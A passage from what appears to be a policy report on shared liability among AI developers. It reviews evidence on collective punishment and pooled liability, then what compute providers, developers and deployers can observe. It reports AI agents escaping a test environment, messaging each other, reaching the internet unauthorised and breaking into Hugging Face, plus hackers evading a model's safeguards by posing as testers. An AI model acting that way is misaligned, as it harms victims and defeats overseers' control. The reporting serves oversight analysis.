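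Benmelech and colleagues compared the number of suicide attackers from each district with the number of houses demolished there the month before. A typical increase in punitive demolitions, about two extra houses in a month, led to 11.7 percent fewer attackers, while a typical increase in precautionary demolitions was associated with 48.7 percent more.

The effect of punitive demolitions was strongest in the first month, faded over the next several, and did not extend to neighboring districts. It appears only after adjusting for lasting differences between districts and for year-to-year changes. Without those adjustments, districts with more demolitions had more attackers, presumably because the army demolished more houses in violent places. The adjustments are reasonable, and the result held up under several other methods. The finding on precautionary demolitions is less secure, because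 only 28 suicide attackers are recorded for those two years and nearly all of the demolitions took place in Gaza.

Benmelech and colleagues describe punitive demolitions as selective because the army chose the houses of particular suspects. But the relatives living there had often done nothing wrong, so this was still collective punishment of a very small group. Human rights organizations have called it a war crime for that reason. Israeli officials said that some relatives had contacted the army to stop a planned attack and save their home, as Levinson's argument predicts, though a few anecdotes can't show how common this was. A family threatened with a precautionary demolition could not save its home by stopping a relative's attack.

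Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found that even random violence could reduce attacks. He compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. The comparison is valid only if the shelling had little to do with how rebellious a village was. According to Good Authority's *Hangover treatments*, a draft of the study attributed 29 percent of the shelling from Russia's main base to drunken soldiers.

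Even if the result is right, it isn't clear that villagers restrained the insurgents. Lyall suggests that the villagers may have blamed the insurgents for the shelling and pressed them to stop, but also that such violence can drive people away and leave insurgents without food, money or shelter. A comparison of villages can also miss revenge that people take elsewhere or much later.

Most research has instead found that violence against civilians leads to more insurgent attacks. Lyall cites a review that lists more than 100 studies and 45 historical cases with this result. After German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in 1941, for example, the number of partisan bands in its region rose from 39 to 74. Lyall objects that such accounts seldom include a similar place that was spared, and that researchers hear from people who joined a rebellion but not from those who were too afraid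 to join.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin's study of the Vietnam War avoids much of this problem. American planners rounded security scores for South Vietnamese hamlets to whole numbers when choosing where to bomb, so Dell and Querubin could compare hamlets just above and just below a rounding point, which were almost the same but faced different amounts of bombing. The heavier bombing increased Communist military and political activity.

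We can learn little about AI companies from the size of these effects, because a company that has to pay for a rival's disaster will not respond with violence. The contrast between the two kinds of demolition is more useful. Punishment seems to have deterred attacks where a small group could avoid it by controlling its own members, and to have backfired where people suffered regardless of what they did. A compute provider that can escape liability by vetting its customers is closer to the first situation, while a developer that has to pay for harm caused by a competitor it can't influence is closer to the second.

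### Group fines in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments come closer to a liability rule because the only penalty is money. Most use a game in which players can keep their tokens or put them into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens.

Chapkovski ran this game with 108 people in groups of three over 15 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens a round and was supposed to contribute at least 11. In a third of the rounds, on average, a computer checked the contributions. Under individual fines, each player who had given too little lost seven tokens. Under group fines, all three players lost seven if any of them had given too little. In some sessions, players could also pay to take tokens away from each other.

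| | Average contribution, individual fines | Average contribution, group fines |
|---|---|---|
| Players can't punish each other | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Players can punish each other | 11.4 | 10.0 |

Without peer punishment, group fines did no better than the alternative, and contributions under either type of fine had fallen to about a quarter of the tokens by the last round. With peer punishment, group fines did significantly worse, although peer pressure should have made them more effective. Most participants considered the group fines unfair.

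However, the fines were too weak to sway a selfish player. Contributing 11 tokens left a player 5.5 worse off, after counting the player's own return from the fund, while the expected fine for giving nothing was about 2.3. Group fines also discourage honest players, because someone who expects a partner to fall short expects to be fined whatever they contribute. The experiment shows that a small group fine doesn't create cooperation, but a larger one might have worked better.

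Duell, Mengel and colleagues (2023) used a larger penalty in *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* and got much better results under one condition. Groups of four played 50 rounds, and each player could contribute all 20 tokens or none. Everyone learned the exact total, but reports of each player's choice were wrong 40 percent of the time. A group penalty cost every member 20 tokens, twice what a player gained by contributing nothing.

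| Type of punishment | Players contributing in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Of individuals, decided afterward | 29% |
| Of the whole group, decided afterward | 30% |
| Of individuals, committed to in advance | 50% |
| Of the whole group, committed to in advance | More than 60% |

Group punishment helped only when players had committed to it before they chose whether to contribute. Without a commitment, the threat wasn't credible, because punishing everyone after a round only cost everyone money. With a commitment, a player who expected the other three to contribute did best by contributing too. The benefit of committing to punishment was more certain than the benefit of punishing the group instead of individuals.

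Cooperation also lasted. In groups with the collective rule in force, 94 percent of players contributed in the final round. But over all 50 rounds, players who could commit to the rule earned no more than players without any punishment, because penalties in the early rounds offset the later gains.

These results depend on frequent feedback, which AI firms would not get from rare catastrophes. After every round, the players knew for certain whether somebody had held back, and they had 50 chances to learn.

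Other experiments suggest that a group's response to punishment depends on who is punishing it and why. Chapkovski describes unpublished work by Eric Dickson in which one player could punish the rest of the group. Punishment briefly raised contributions when the punisher gained from them, and lowered contributions when the punisher's interests conflicted with the group's. In another experiment, the threat of punishing all officials who took bribes did not stop individuals from taking them.

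Punishment doesn't always improve people's behavior, even when it reaches the right people. In *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, groups contributed toward a shared target and could impose sanctions on subgroups of three players. The subgroups that gave least received the most sanctions, but their contributions did not catch up with the others'.

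### Charging a careful firm

The moral objection to collective punishment is that people should answer only for what they have done. George Fletcher, a law professor at Columbia University, accepts that a group can share guilt but denies that this justifies punishing it collectively. In *Collective sanctions widely realized*, he was discussing threats of mass destruction against tribes, which are very different from financial liability for a technology company. Defenders of shared liability can reply that a firm enters the AI business by choice and can lose only money.

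The argument from choice is fairly good for a company founded after the law takes effect, because it knows the terms, much as someone who buys an apartment knows that the owners' association may charge everyone for damage that one resident caused. The argument is weaker for a developer that has already spent billions of dollars and would lose that investment by leaving the industry. A developer also can't choose its competitors, whereas borrowers in the most successful lending groups chose their partners, and medieval merchants could at least press their own town to punish a cheat.

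Consent may also affect whether the rule works. In the experiment by Duell and colleagues, each player voted on the collective rule, and the computer followed the vote of one player picked at random, so among groups with equal support for the rule, some got it and others did not. With two supporters out of four, the rule raised the contribution rate from 43 to 76 percent. With only one supporter, the contribution rate rose from 44 to 55 percent and average earnings were about four tokens lower, but both differences could be due to chance. A liability pool that most AI companies opposed might therefore achieve much less than one that most of them wanted.

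Collective liability is easier to defend when the penalty is only money. Miceli and Segerson observe that modern group liability mostly exists to compensate victims, and that society sees less harm in making an innocent party pay for this purpose than in punishing one. Shareholders can spread their investments, and a company can raise its prices to cover a known risk. But a large enough bill also puts employees out of work and leaves lenders unpaid. A cap on what any firm could owe for another's disaster would answer much of this objection, though it would leave less money for victims.

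Neither argument helps much in deciding which firms should pay. A host that ignored warnings about a customer is partly at fault, and making it pay is close to ordinary negligence liability. For a competitor that had no part in the attack and no way to prevent it, the only justification for the monitoring duty is that it will make somebody safer. If competitors cannot influence each other's safeguards, a tax on the whole industry could compensate victims just as well, without treating any firm as responsible for the attack.

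## Industries whose members pay for each other's disasters

American nuclear operators must help pay for accidents at one another's plants, and they also inspect one another. This makes them the closest precedent for shared liability among rival AI companies. Insurers and the members of financial clearing houses also cover each other's failures, but they have done much less to prevent those failures.

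### A bill for every reactor

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help the new nuclear power industry, whose companies feared ruinous lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how reactor operators share the cost of an accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
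| Shared charge | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million each | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million each | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed limit |

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so it could take almost seven years to collect the full charge. The law also caps the industry's total liability well below the damage the worst accidents can do. The Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident at three reactors on one American site would be $47.8 billion.

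The shared charge is the same for every reactor, regardless of how safe it is or who caused the accident. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage at a plant whose owner has only that one reactor. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and owners pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company with 20 reactors pays $2 billion, while the owner of the damaged plant pays $100 million. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of this accident by 0.1 percentage points would save the plant's owner an average of $100,000 a year in charges, and the larger company $2 million. The charge therefore gives the larger company 20 times as much financial reason to care about the plant's safety as it gives the plant's owner.

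A bad accident would destroy the owner's reactor, which gives it a much stronger reason to be careful. The shared charge adds little to that reason, because the other owners start paying once the $500 million is gone, even if the company at fault still has billions. Under the trigger Friedman considers cleanest for AI, rivals would pay only after the responsible company had nothing left.

The Act also makes operators accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release, give up most of their legal defenses. Reactor builders and parts suppliers rarely have to worry about claims from an American accident, because the operator's coverage pays those too. Nuclear law spreads liability among rivals and largely removes it from the supply chain. If Congress copied this for AI, developers would pay for each other's disasters, and compute providers would have no new reason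 to check on their customers.

Nuclear suppliers do share one cost, the American contribution to an international fund that compensates for nuclear accidents. A 2007 law requires them to pay it, but in 2025 the Energy Department was still working on the formula for dividing it among them.

Incidents caused by theft or sabotage can also lead to claims under the nuclear insurance system, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue for the same rule when someone misuses an AI system.

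### Inspectors from other plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, and its report describes in detail how INPO worked around 2010.

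INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and one or two more on its report. It watched staff deal with simulated emergencies and looked at how the plant learned from its mistakes. INPO paid industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as the people they were inspecting.

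INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the heads of all 26 utilities together and told them every site's grade. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterward, INPO announced only the sites with a 1.

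The grades also affect insurance, though not the shared charge. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to the plants and the cost of cleaning them up. NEIL can look at the grades in INPO's office, and it charges less for sites with good ones. It also expects its policyholders to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight. Federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names NEIL as the only company that provides it. A utility that left INPO would therefore risk losing insurance it needs to operate.

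INPO's best-known success also depended on the federal regulator, because peer pressure worked only once the company needed permission to restart its plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but for more than two years the company did not respond adequately. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to close. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, an INPO panel condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

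### Shared money or shared fear

American reactors have become much safer since 1979. INPO's president told the oil spill commission that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, reports that estimated risk at a range of plants fell by a factor of 3 to 7 over about 20 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission evidently agrees about the trend. In March 2026 it voted for changes that, along with others, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

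The shared charge, INPO and the regulator all applied to the whole industry at once, so these figures can't separate their effects. The timing suggests that the charge mattered least. Congress introduced it in 1975 at only $5 million per reactor and raised it to $63 million in 1988, long after INPO had begun inspecting plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, describes the industry before Three Mile Island as fragmented, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself", so the small shared charge had not led utilities to watch one another.

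Three Mile Island never triggered the charge. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the cover then available for one plant. No accident since has reached the second layer, so no utility has ever had to compensate the victims of another utility's accident.

The utilities feared that another meltdown could turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close or restrict every plant. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said the industry knew "we sink or swim together" (Claims Journal, 2010). He also said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about its coal plants. Drawing on Rees's research, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) attributes the success of the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of government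 action.

Running a plant well was also profitable. Reactors produced about 63 percent of their maximum output in the 1980s and 91 percent by 2010. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is roughly 2.5 million extra megawatt-hours a year, worth about $98 million at $40 each. An owner can owe at most $24.7 million per reactor per year in shared charges, and only after a disaster. Many measures that prevent accidents, such as good maintenance, also prevent outages. The economist Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 study that reactors became safer and produced more after utilities sold them to independent companies that profited directly from higher output. The sales did not change the shared charge. AI developers can't count on safety being similarly profitable, because a safeguard against bioterrorism may block some of ordinary customers' requests without benefiting them in any other way.

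Other industries have tried self-regulation with less pressure behind it. According to the oil spill commission, electric utilities persuaded the government to let them manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also runs nuclear plants that INPO inspects. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program, founded after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, relied largely on peer pressure. The commission thought this had worked, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox had found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance no faster than other chemical companies. At the time the program had no independent inspections and rarely punished anyone.

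The commission favored a similar institute for oil drilling but doubted that companies could simply copy INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while oil companies drill in new places with new technology and worry about revealing secrets. AI developers are more like the oil companies in this respect. They also compete for the same customers, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping each other.

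### When an insurer fails

Friedman modeled his proposal on guaranty associations, most of which states created in the 1970s for property and liability insurers. In theory, they could have made insurers either more reckless or safer. Customers no longer had to worry much about an insurer's finances, so a risky company could still attract business. But its competitors now had to pay if it failed, which gave them a reason to watch it or to press regulators to do so.

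In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith compared insurers' investments before and after states created their guaranty funds, using the fact that states did so at different times. Insurers owned by shareholders moved into riskier assets, but mutual insurers did not, presumably because their customers are also their owners and have less to gain from riskier investments. Any monitoring the funds encouraged was too weak to offset the added incentive to take risks.

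The increase in risk is a problem for Friedman, because guaranty funds already have the safeguard he recommends against moral hazard, which is to pay only once an insurer has become insolvent. But the reason risk increased may not apply to AI. Before the funds existed, customers who feared losing their coverage could avoid a financially weak insurer. The victims of an AI-assisted attack never chose the developer and had no way to punish it beforehand, so promising to compensate them doesn't remove any existing pressure on developers to be careful. The study is therefore weak evidence that Friedman's rule would make developers more reckless, and better evidence that their rivals might not restrain them.

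A second study from 1997, *The Role of Monitoring in Reducing the Moral Hazard Problem Associated with Government Guarantees*, is more encouraging. Elijah Brewer, Thomas Mondschean and Philip Strahan found that life insurers took less risk in states where the industry itself bore the cost of a competitor's failure. In many other states, insurers can subtract what they pay into the guaranty fund from their state taxes over several years, so taxpayers bear most or all of the cost.

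Insurers have no general right to inspect a competitor's books, so if the difference comes from monitoring, it probably works through regulators. Companies that expect to pay for a failure have a reason to want strict supervision. But states that refuse the tax credit may also be stricter in other ways, which the study can't completely rule out. Even so, if a legislature adopted Friedman's rule and then let AI companies deduct their payments from other taxes, it would probably weaken the only incentive the rule is supposed to create.

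### A trader who lost other people's money

A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers in a financial market and guarantees their trades. Each member posts collateral, called *margin*, against its own losses and also pays into a default fund. If a member can't cover its losses, the clearing house uses that member's money first, then usually some of its own, and then the other members' contributions to the fund.

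In September 2018, members of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm had to cover another member's losses. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts with his own money, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. It widened sharply in a single day, and he couldn't provide the extra margin that Nasdaq demanded. After Nasdaq sold his positions to other members, €114 million of losses remained. Nasdaq paid €7 million, and the other members paid €107 million from their default fund, about two-thirds of the total fund. They had to refill it within days.

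The members had a strong financial reason to worry about Aas, who was well known as one of the richest traders in Norway. But a clearing house keeps each member's positions confidential, so his competitors could not see how large his bet was compared with the market or with his collateral. Only Nasdaq could see this or demand more margin from him. The members could at most have pressed for stricter general rules. Sweden's financial regulator later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for shortcomings in its risk management.

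Nasdaq stood to lose only €7 million of its own money before the members' money was used, so it had much less at stake than the members, even though it had information they lacked. A liability pool for AI could repeat this mistake if a small central body held the developers' confidential test results while the developers bore the losses.

### Will rivals police the reckless firm?

Friedman argues that the moral hazard remaining under his rule could even be useful. A company that can't pay for a catastrophe already ignores part of the risk, and today the public bears the consequences. Under his rule its rivals would bear them instead, so they would have more reason to stop the company if it became more reckless.

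His argument holds up to a point. Suppose a developer's disaster would cost each of two rivals $9.5 billion. If the developer takes fewer precautions and the yearly chance of disaster rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, each rival's expected cost rises from $9.5 million to $28.5 million a year. Each should be willing to spend up to $19 million a year to reverse the change, provided it learns of the change and can act on it. Aas's competitors could do neither, and the insurers could at best complain to a regulator. The utilities could do both, but through an organization they built for other reasons.

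Rivals' inability to act matters most if they have to pay before the company at fault has lost everything, because that company then has less reason to be careful. For that case, Friedman suggests that the rivals' payments could be loans the responsible company must repay, and that a company that triggers them could lose access to government grants and legal protections. A loan is a good idea if the company survives, but it has little effect on one that is already bankrupt.

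Friedman also expects companies to protect themselves by forming mutual insurers, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete. Members with better safety practices could buy more coverage or pay less. This is his most promising route to monitoring, because an insurer can require an inspection before it agrees to pay. His rule would not make anyone join, though, and a reckless developer that expected to fail an inspection would have good reason to stay out.

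### Trout's conditions for AI insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, examines when insurance makes companies safer despite the moral hazard it creates. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but he is frank about how often insurers fail. Some have helped their customers hide damaging information instead of preventing harm.

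Trout thinks insurers do most to prevent losses when they cover a few large companies against catastrophes. An insurer with thousands of small policies can adjust its prices as claims come in, but one that could go bankrupt after a single claim has to study the danger in advance. Studies of pollution insurance broadly fit this view. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, but its effect on small, frequent releases was weak or even harmful.

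He would require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more for named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as biological attacks. Developers could not meet the requirement with a *captive*, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. A captive would have little reason to challenge its parent, and the largest technology companies already have captives.

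Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell this much cover, and Trout would use that refusal to pressure the developers. They could form a mutual, as the utilities did with NEIL, or the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, probably at much higher premiums. Either way, one specialist insurer would cover the whole group, so it could afford expert inspectors and would not lose customers to a competitor that copied its safety research.

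A mutual would also be a liability pool. If five developers shared the risk equally and one caused a $2 billion loss, the other four would pay $1.6 billion of it. Unlike Friedman's rule alone, a mutual would have a contract allowing the insurer to inspect members and refuse to cover them. The threat of refusal would be serious because the law would require developers to have cover.

Trout prefers strict liability partly because, under negligence, a single insurer covering the whole industry would have less reason to pay for new safeguards. Courts judge care largely by industry practice, so a new safeguard could raise the standard for all the insurer's customers. The insurer might still help the worst developers catch up to the existing standard. Under strict liability, a new safeguard that prevents attacks saves the insurer money whatever the industry's standard is.

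Pricing this insurance would be difficult. Insurers have generally coped with dangers they recognized but couldn't measure well, such as nuclear accidents, but did badly with those they hadn't thought about, including the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the pandemic. An AI-assisted biological attack is at least a recognized danger. Trout suggests that even if an insurer couldn't tell which developers were safer, it could charge larger operations more and require certain safeguards as a condition of cover.

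He is less optimistic about deliberate misuse than about accidents, because criminals change their methods and can move from a well-protected target to a weaker one. Insurers have struggled with this in computer security. A mutual that covered every leading developer might do better, since it would pay whichever member's model the attacker used and so would have a reason to strengthen its weakest member's safeguards. It would have no influence over a developer outside the pool, and an attacker could download that developer's open-weight model.

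Trout considers national compensation funds the worst arrangement for safety. His example is the American oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. A company's payments don't fall when it becomes safer, so he would accept such a fund only alongside strict regulation. The nuclear industry's shared charge has the same weakness, but INPO, NEIL and the NRC could each act against a careless operator.

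### What made pools monitor

| Pool | What members could learn about each other | Who could restrain a reckless member | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Every plant's grade, and much more through shared inspectors | The NRC, INPO and NEIL | Intensive peer monitoring and better safety, probably not because of the shared charge |
| Property and liability insurers | Mostly published accounts | State regulators | Shareholder-owned insurers took more risk after states created the funds |
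| Life insurers | Mostly published accounts | State regulators | Less risk where the industry paid than where taxpayers did |
| Members of Nasdaq Clearing | Not each other's positions | Nasdaq | Members lost €107 million on one trader's bet |

Owing money for a competitor's failure was not enough to make the members of any of these pools monitor each other. The nuclear operators did monitor each other, mostly under pressure from outside the pool. They did so because they shared a danger larger than the payment they would legally owe, had inspectors who could enter every plant, and could lose their insurance or license if they ignored the inspectors' findings.

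Members of an AI pool would have more reason to police each other than nuclear owners do, because so few companies develop the most advanced models that each would bear a larger share of the losses. A nuclear owner risks at most $165.9 million per reactor for someone else's accident, while the two rival developers in the moral hazard example each stood to lose $9.5 billion. With that much at stake, developers might create an inspectorate before they have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. It would be harder to staff than INPO, which relies on engineers from other utilities, because few AI developers would let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks studying how their next model works. An AI inspectorate would probably need permanent staff, with salaries high enough to compete with the companies it inspects.

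## What firms in the AI supply chain can see and stop

Suppliers and customers already learn about each other through ordinary business, whereas developers would have to set up an inspection body to watch their rivals. A cloud company, for instance, knows how many chips a tenant uses because it bills for them. This information rarely reveals what an attacker is planning, and some firms that could easily cut an attacker off have almost no way of recognizing one.

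### Compute providers

Because cloud companies charge by use, they already measure chip-hours, arithmetic operations and energy. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, add that these companies can cut off a customer immediately, much as a bank can freeze an account. But a company can't tell from a count of chip-hours whether the customer is designing a drug or a weapon.

Researchers hope to learn more through *workload classification*, which infers the type of computing from outward signs without reading the customer's code or data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power drawn by one Nvidia chip as it ran 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI programs, taking 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training from *inference* (running a finished model) and from other computing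 with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

An error rate of 3 percent is still high for a cloud company with many honest customers. Suppose 100 of its 100,000 jobs are hidden training runs, and the classifier mislabels 3 percent of each type of job. It would flag 97 of the hidden runs along with 2,997 legitimate jobs, so about 97 percent of its alarms would be false. Testing the same job several times would help if the errors were independent.

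Customers may also try to fool the classifier by making training look like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of doing this, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised. The same paper also describes a rival method that recognized inference jobs 87 to 93 percent of the time but added at least 1,200 percent overhead, which no commercial cloud would accept.

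Even a classifier that detected training perfectly would be of limited use against catastrophic misuse, because an attacker needs to use a model but may never train one. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current efforts to regulate computing as "a governance of training". It notes that people can also get more out of an existing model by running it longer or many times over, sometimes at a cost comparable to that of a small training run. A provider that watched only for training would miss this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

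Classification would be most useful against a company that secretly rents thousands of chips for a large training run. It would do little to stop someone who spends a few thousand dollars to remove a model's safeguards, because such a small job would hardly stand out.

A compute provider could learn more by looking at the customer's data, but its contract usually allows this only when necessary to run the service or obey the law. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that close tracking could expose trade secrets such as training techniques. They also worry that officials with broad power to cut off computing might use it against companies they dislike. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests *confidential computing* as a partial solution, since it could let a customer prove particular facts about a job without revealing its code or data. For example, a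 customer might prove that it was running an approved version of a model, but this wouldn't reveal what the model's users were asking.

American privacy law restricts what a provider may disclose more than what it may look at. The Stored Communications Act generally bars online services open to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. A cloud company that found plans for an imminent attack could therefore usually tell the police, but it could not freely share a customer's files with other AI firms to ask whether they had seen anything similar.

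Government rules on cloud customers have concentrated on who the customer is and where it comes from:

- **January 2024.** The Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, and Curl and Rozenshtein still described such requirements as in flux in March 2026.
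- **January 2026.** For certain chips licensed for export to China, the Federal Register (2026) sets out a condition that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.
- **November 2026.** Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the United States now requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies based in arms-embargoed countries, including China.

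The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries. Catastrophic misuse is a different problem. An American planning it would pass most identity checks if he had a valid credit card and no criminal record.

### Developers that run their own models

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can see much more, because every request passes through its systems. It can train the model to decline dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, limit how fast a customer can send requests, suspend the customer's account and alert the police.

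Some developers publish reports on the misuse they find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude Code in attempts to break into about 30 organizations. The hackers posed as security testers and split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September, closed the accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities. Reports like this show that a developer can detect and interrupt a serious attack, but they don't show how much misuse developers miss.

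Privacy terms also limit what developers can see. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the developer doesn't store their requests. This protects the customers' secrets, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later needs to work out which model an attacker used.

A developer often doesn't know what its model is being used for, either. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) studies system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. The developer writes some of these instructions and the deployer adds others, and most parties see only their own. In some supply chains, nobody is well placed to understand the full set. A developer that runs the model processes all of the text, so it could in principle read the deployer's instructions. But it still wouldn't know whether a question about growing bacteria came from a biology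 student or from someone who had failed the deployer's background checks.

### Fine-tuners and hosts

If a fine-tuner uses the developer's servers, the developer can examine the training examples, test the new model and refuse to run it. If the fine-tuner works on a downloaded copy instead, the developer sees only what the fine-tuner chooses to share.

Further training can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes without the fine-tuner intending it. The fine-tuner is the obvious firm to retest the model, because it knows what it changed and can compare the model before and after. But it usually can't see how the developer trained the original, so it may not know which dangers to test for. Once it sells the finished model to other businesses, it depends on them to tell it who the users are.

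A model host like Fireworks runs the model on its own machines, so it can read or filter requests and suspend customers much as a developer can. A host that only stores model files for download can see which account downloaded a file and when. It can delete the file from its site, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### Deployers and the firms beyond them

Deployers are usually closest to the user. They may know the user's name, employer, payment details and history, and they understand what the product is for. A company that sells an AI laboratory assistant to universities would have good reason to suspect a new customer who had no laboratory and asked only about making toxins. It could refuse the requests, close the account or report the customer.

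As Neumann and colleagues point out, deployers often lack information about the model's limitations. A deployer may notice an odd customer without knowing that the model can give that customer something dangerous, while the developer knows about the danger but never deals with the customer. Liability along the chain might give them a reason to share what they know, if their contracts and privacy law allow it.

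Firms can see even less beyond the companies they deal with directly. Cen and colleagues write that we know little about how models, data and computing move between organizations. More than half of the organizations on their map appear fewer than three times in the data, and coverage is best around the largest developers. A small fine-tuner that strips out safeguards and sells to anyone is probably among the least documented businesses in the chain.

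The attacks on South Korean banks show how this fragmentation helps an attacker. The attacker combined products from different companies, each of which could have seen at most part of the work. One developer might have noticed a request for help with a program, and another might have noticed a question about a network. Neither would necessarily have had grounds to close the account.

### The Hugging Face incident

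An incident in July 2026 raises doubts about how well a developer can see what even its own models are doing. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. Agents running on these models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a loss of control in testing rather than misuse.

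The intrusion peaked between July 11 and July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, which connected separate warning signs in its security data. When Hugging Face published this account on July 16, it had stopped the attack and informed law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI didn't know the source of the attack either. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on July 17 as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on the company's systems, but staff did not at first connect it to Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face about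 them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

The two sides of the later lawsuit describe this discovery differently. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In a complaint filed on November 16, the Attorney General of California states that OpenAI "claims that it only became aware of its loss of control" after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. OpenAI's timeline supports part of each version. Its alarm of July 19 started the internal investigation, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to establish that its agents were the attackers. Willison (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental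 attack*, based on a talk OpenAI's staff gave in August.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of those messages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI says it has since devoted more computing power to monitoring its models' reasoning and isolated its tests more strictly.

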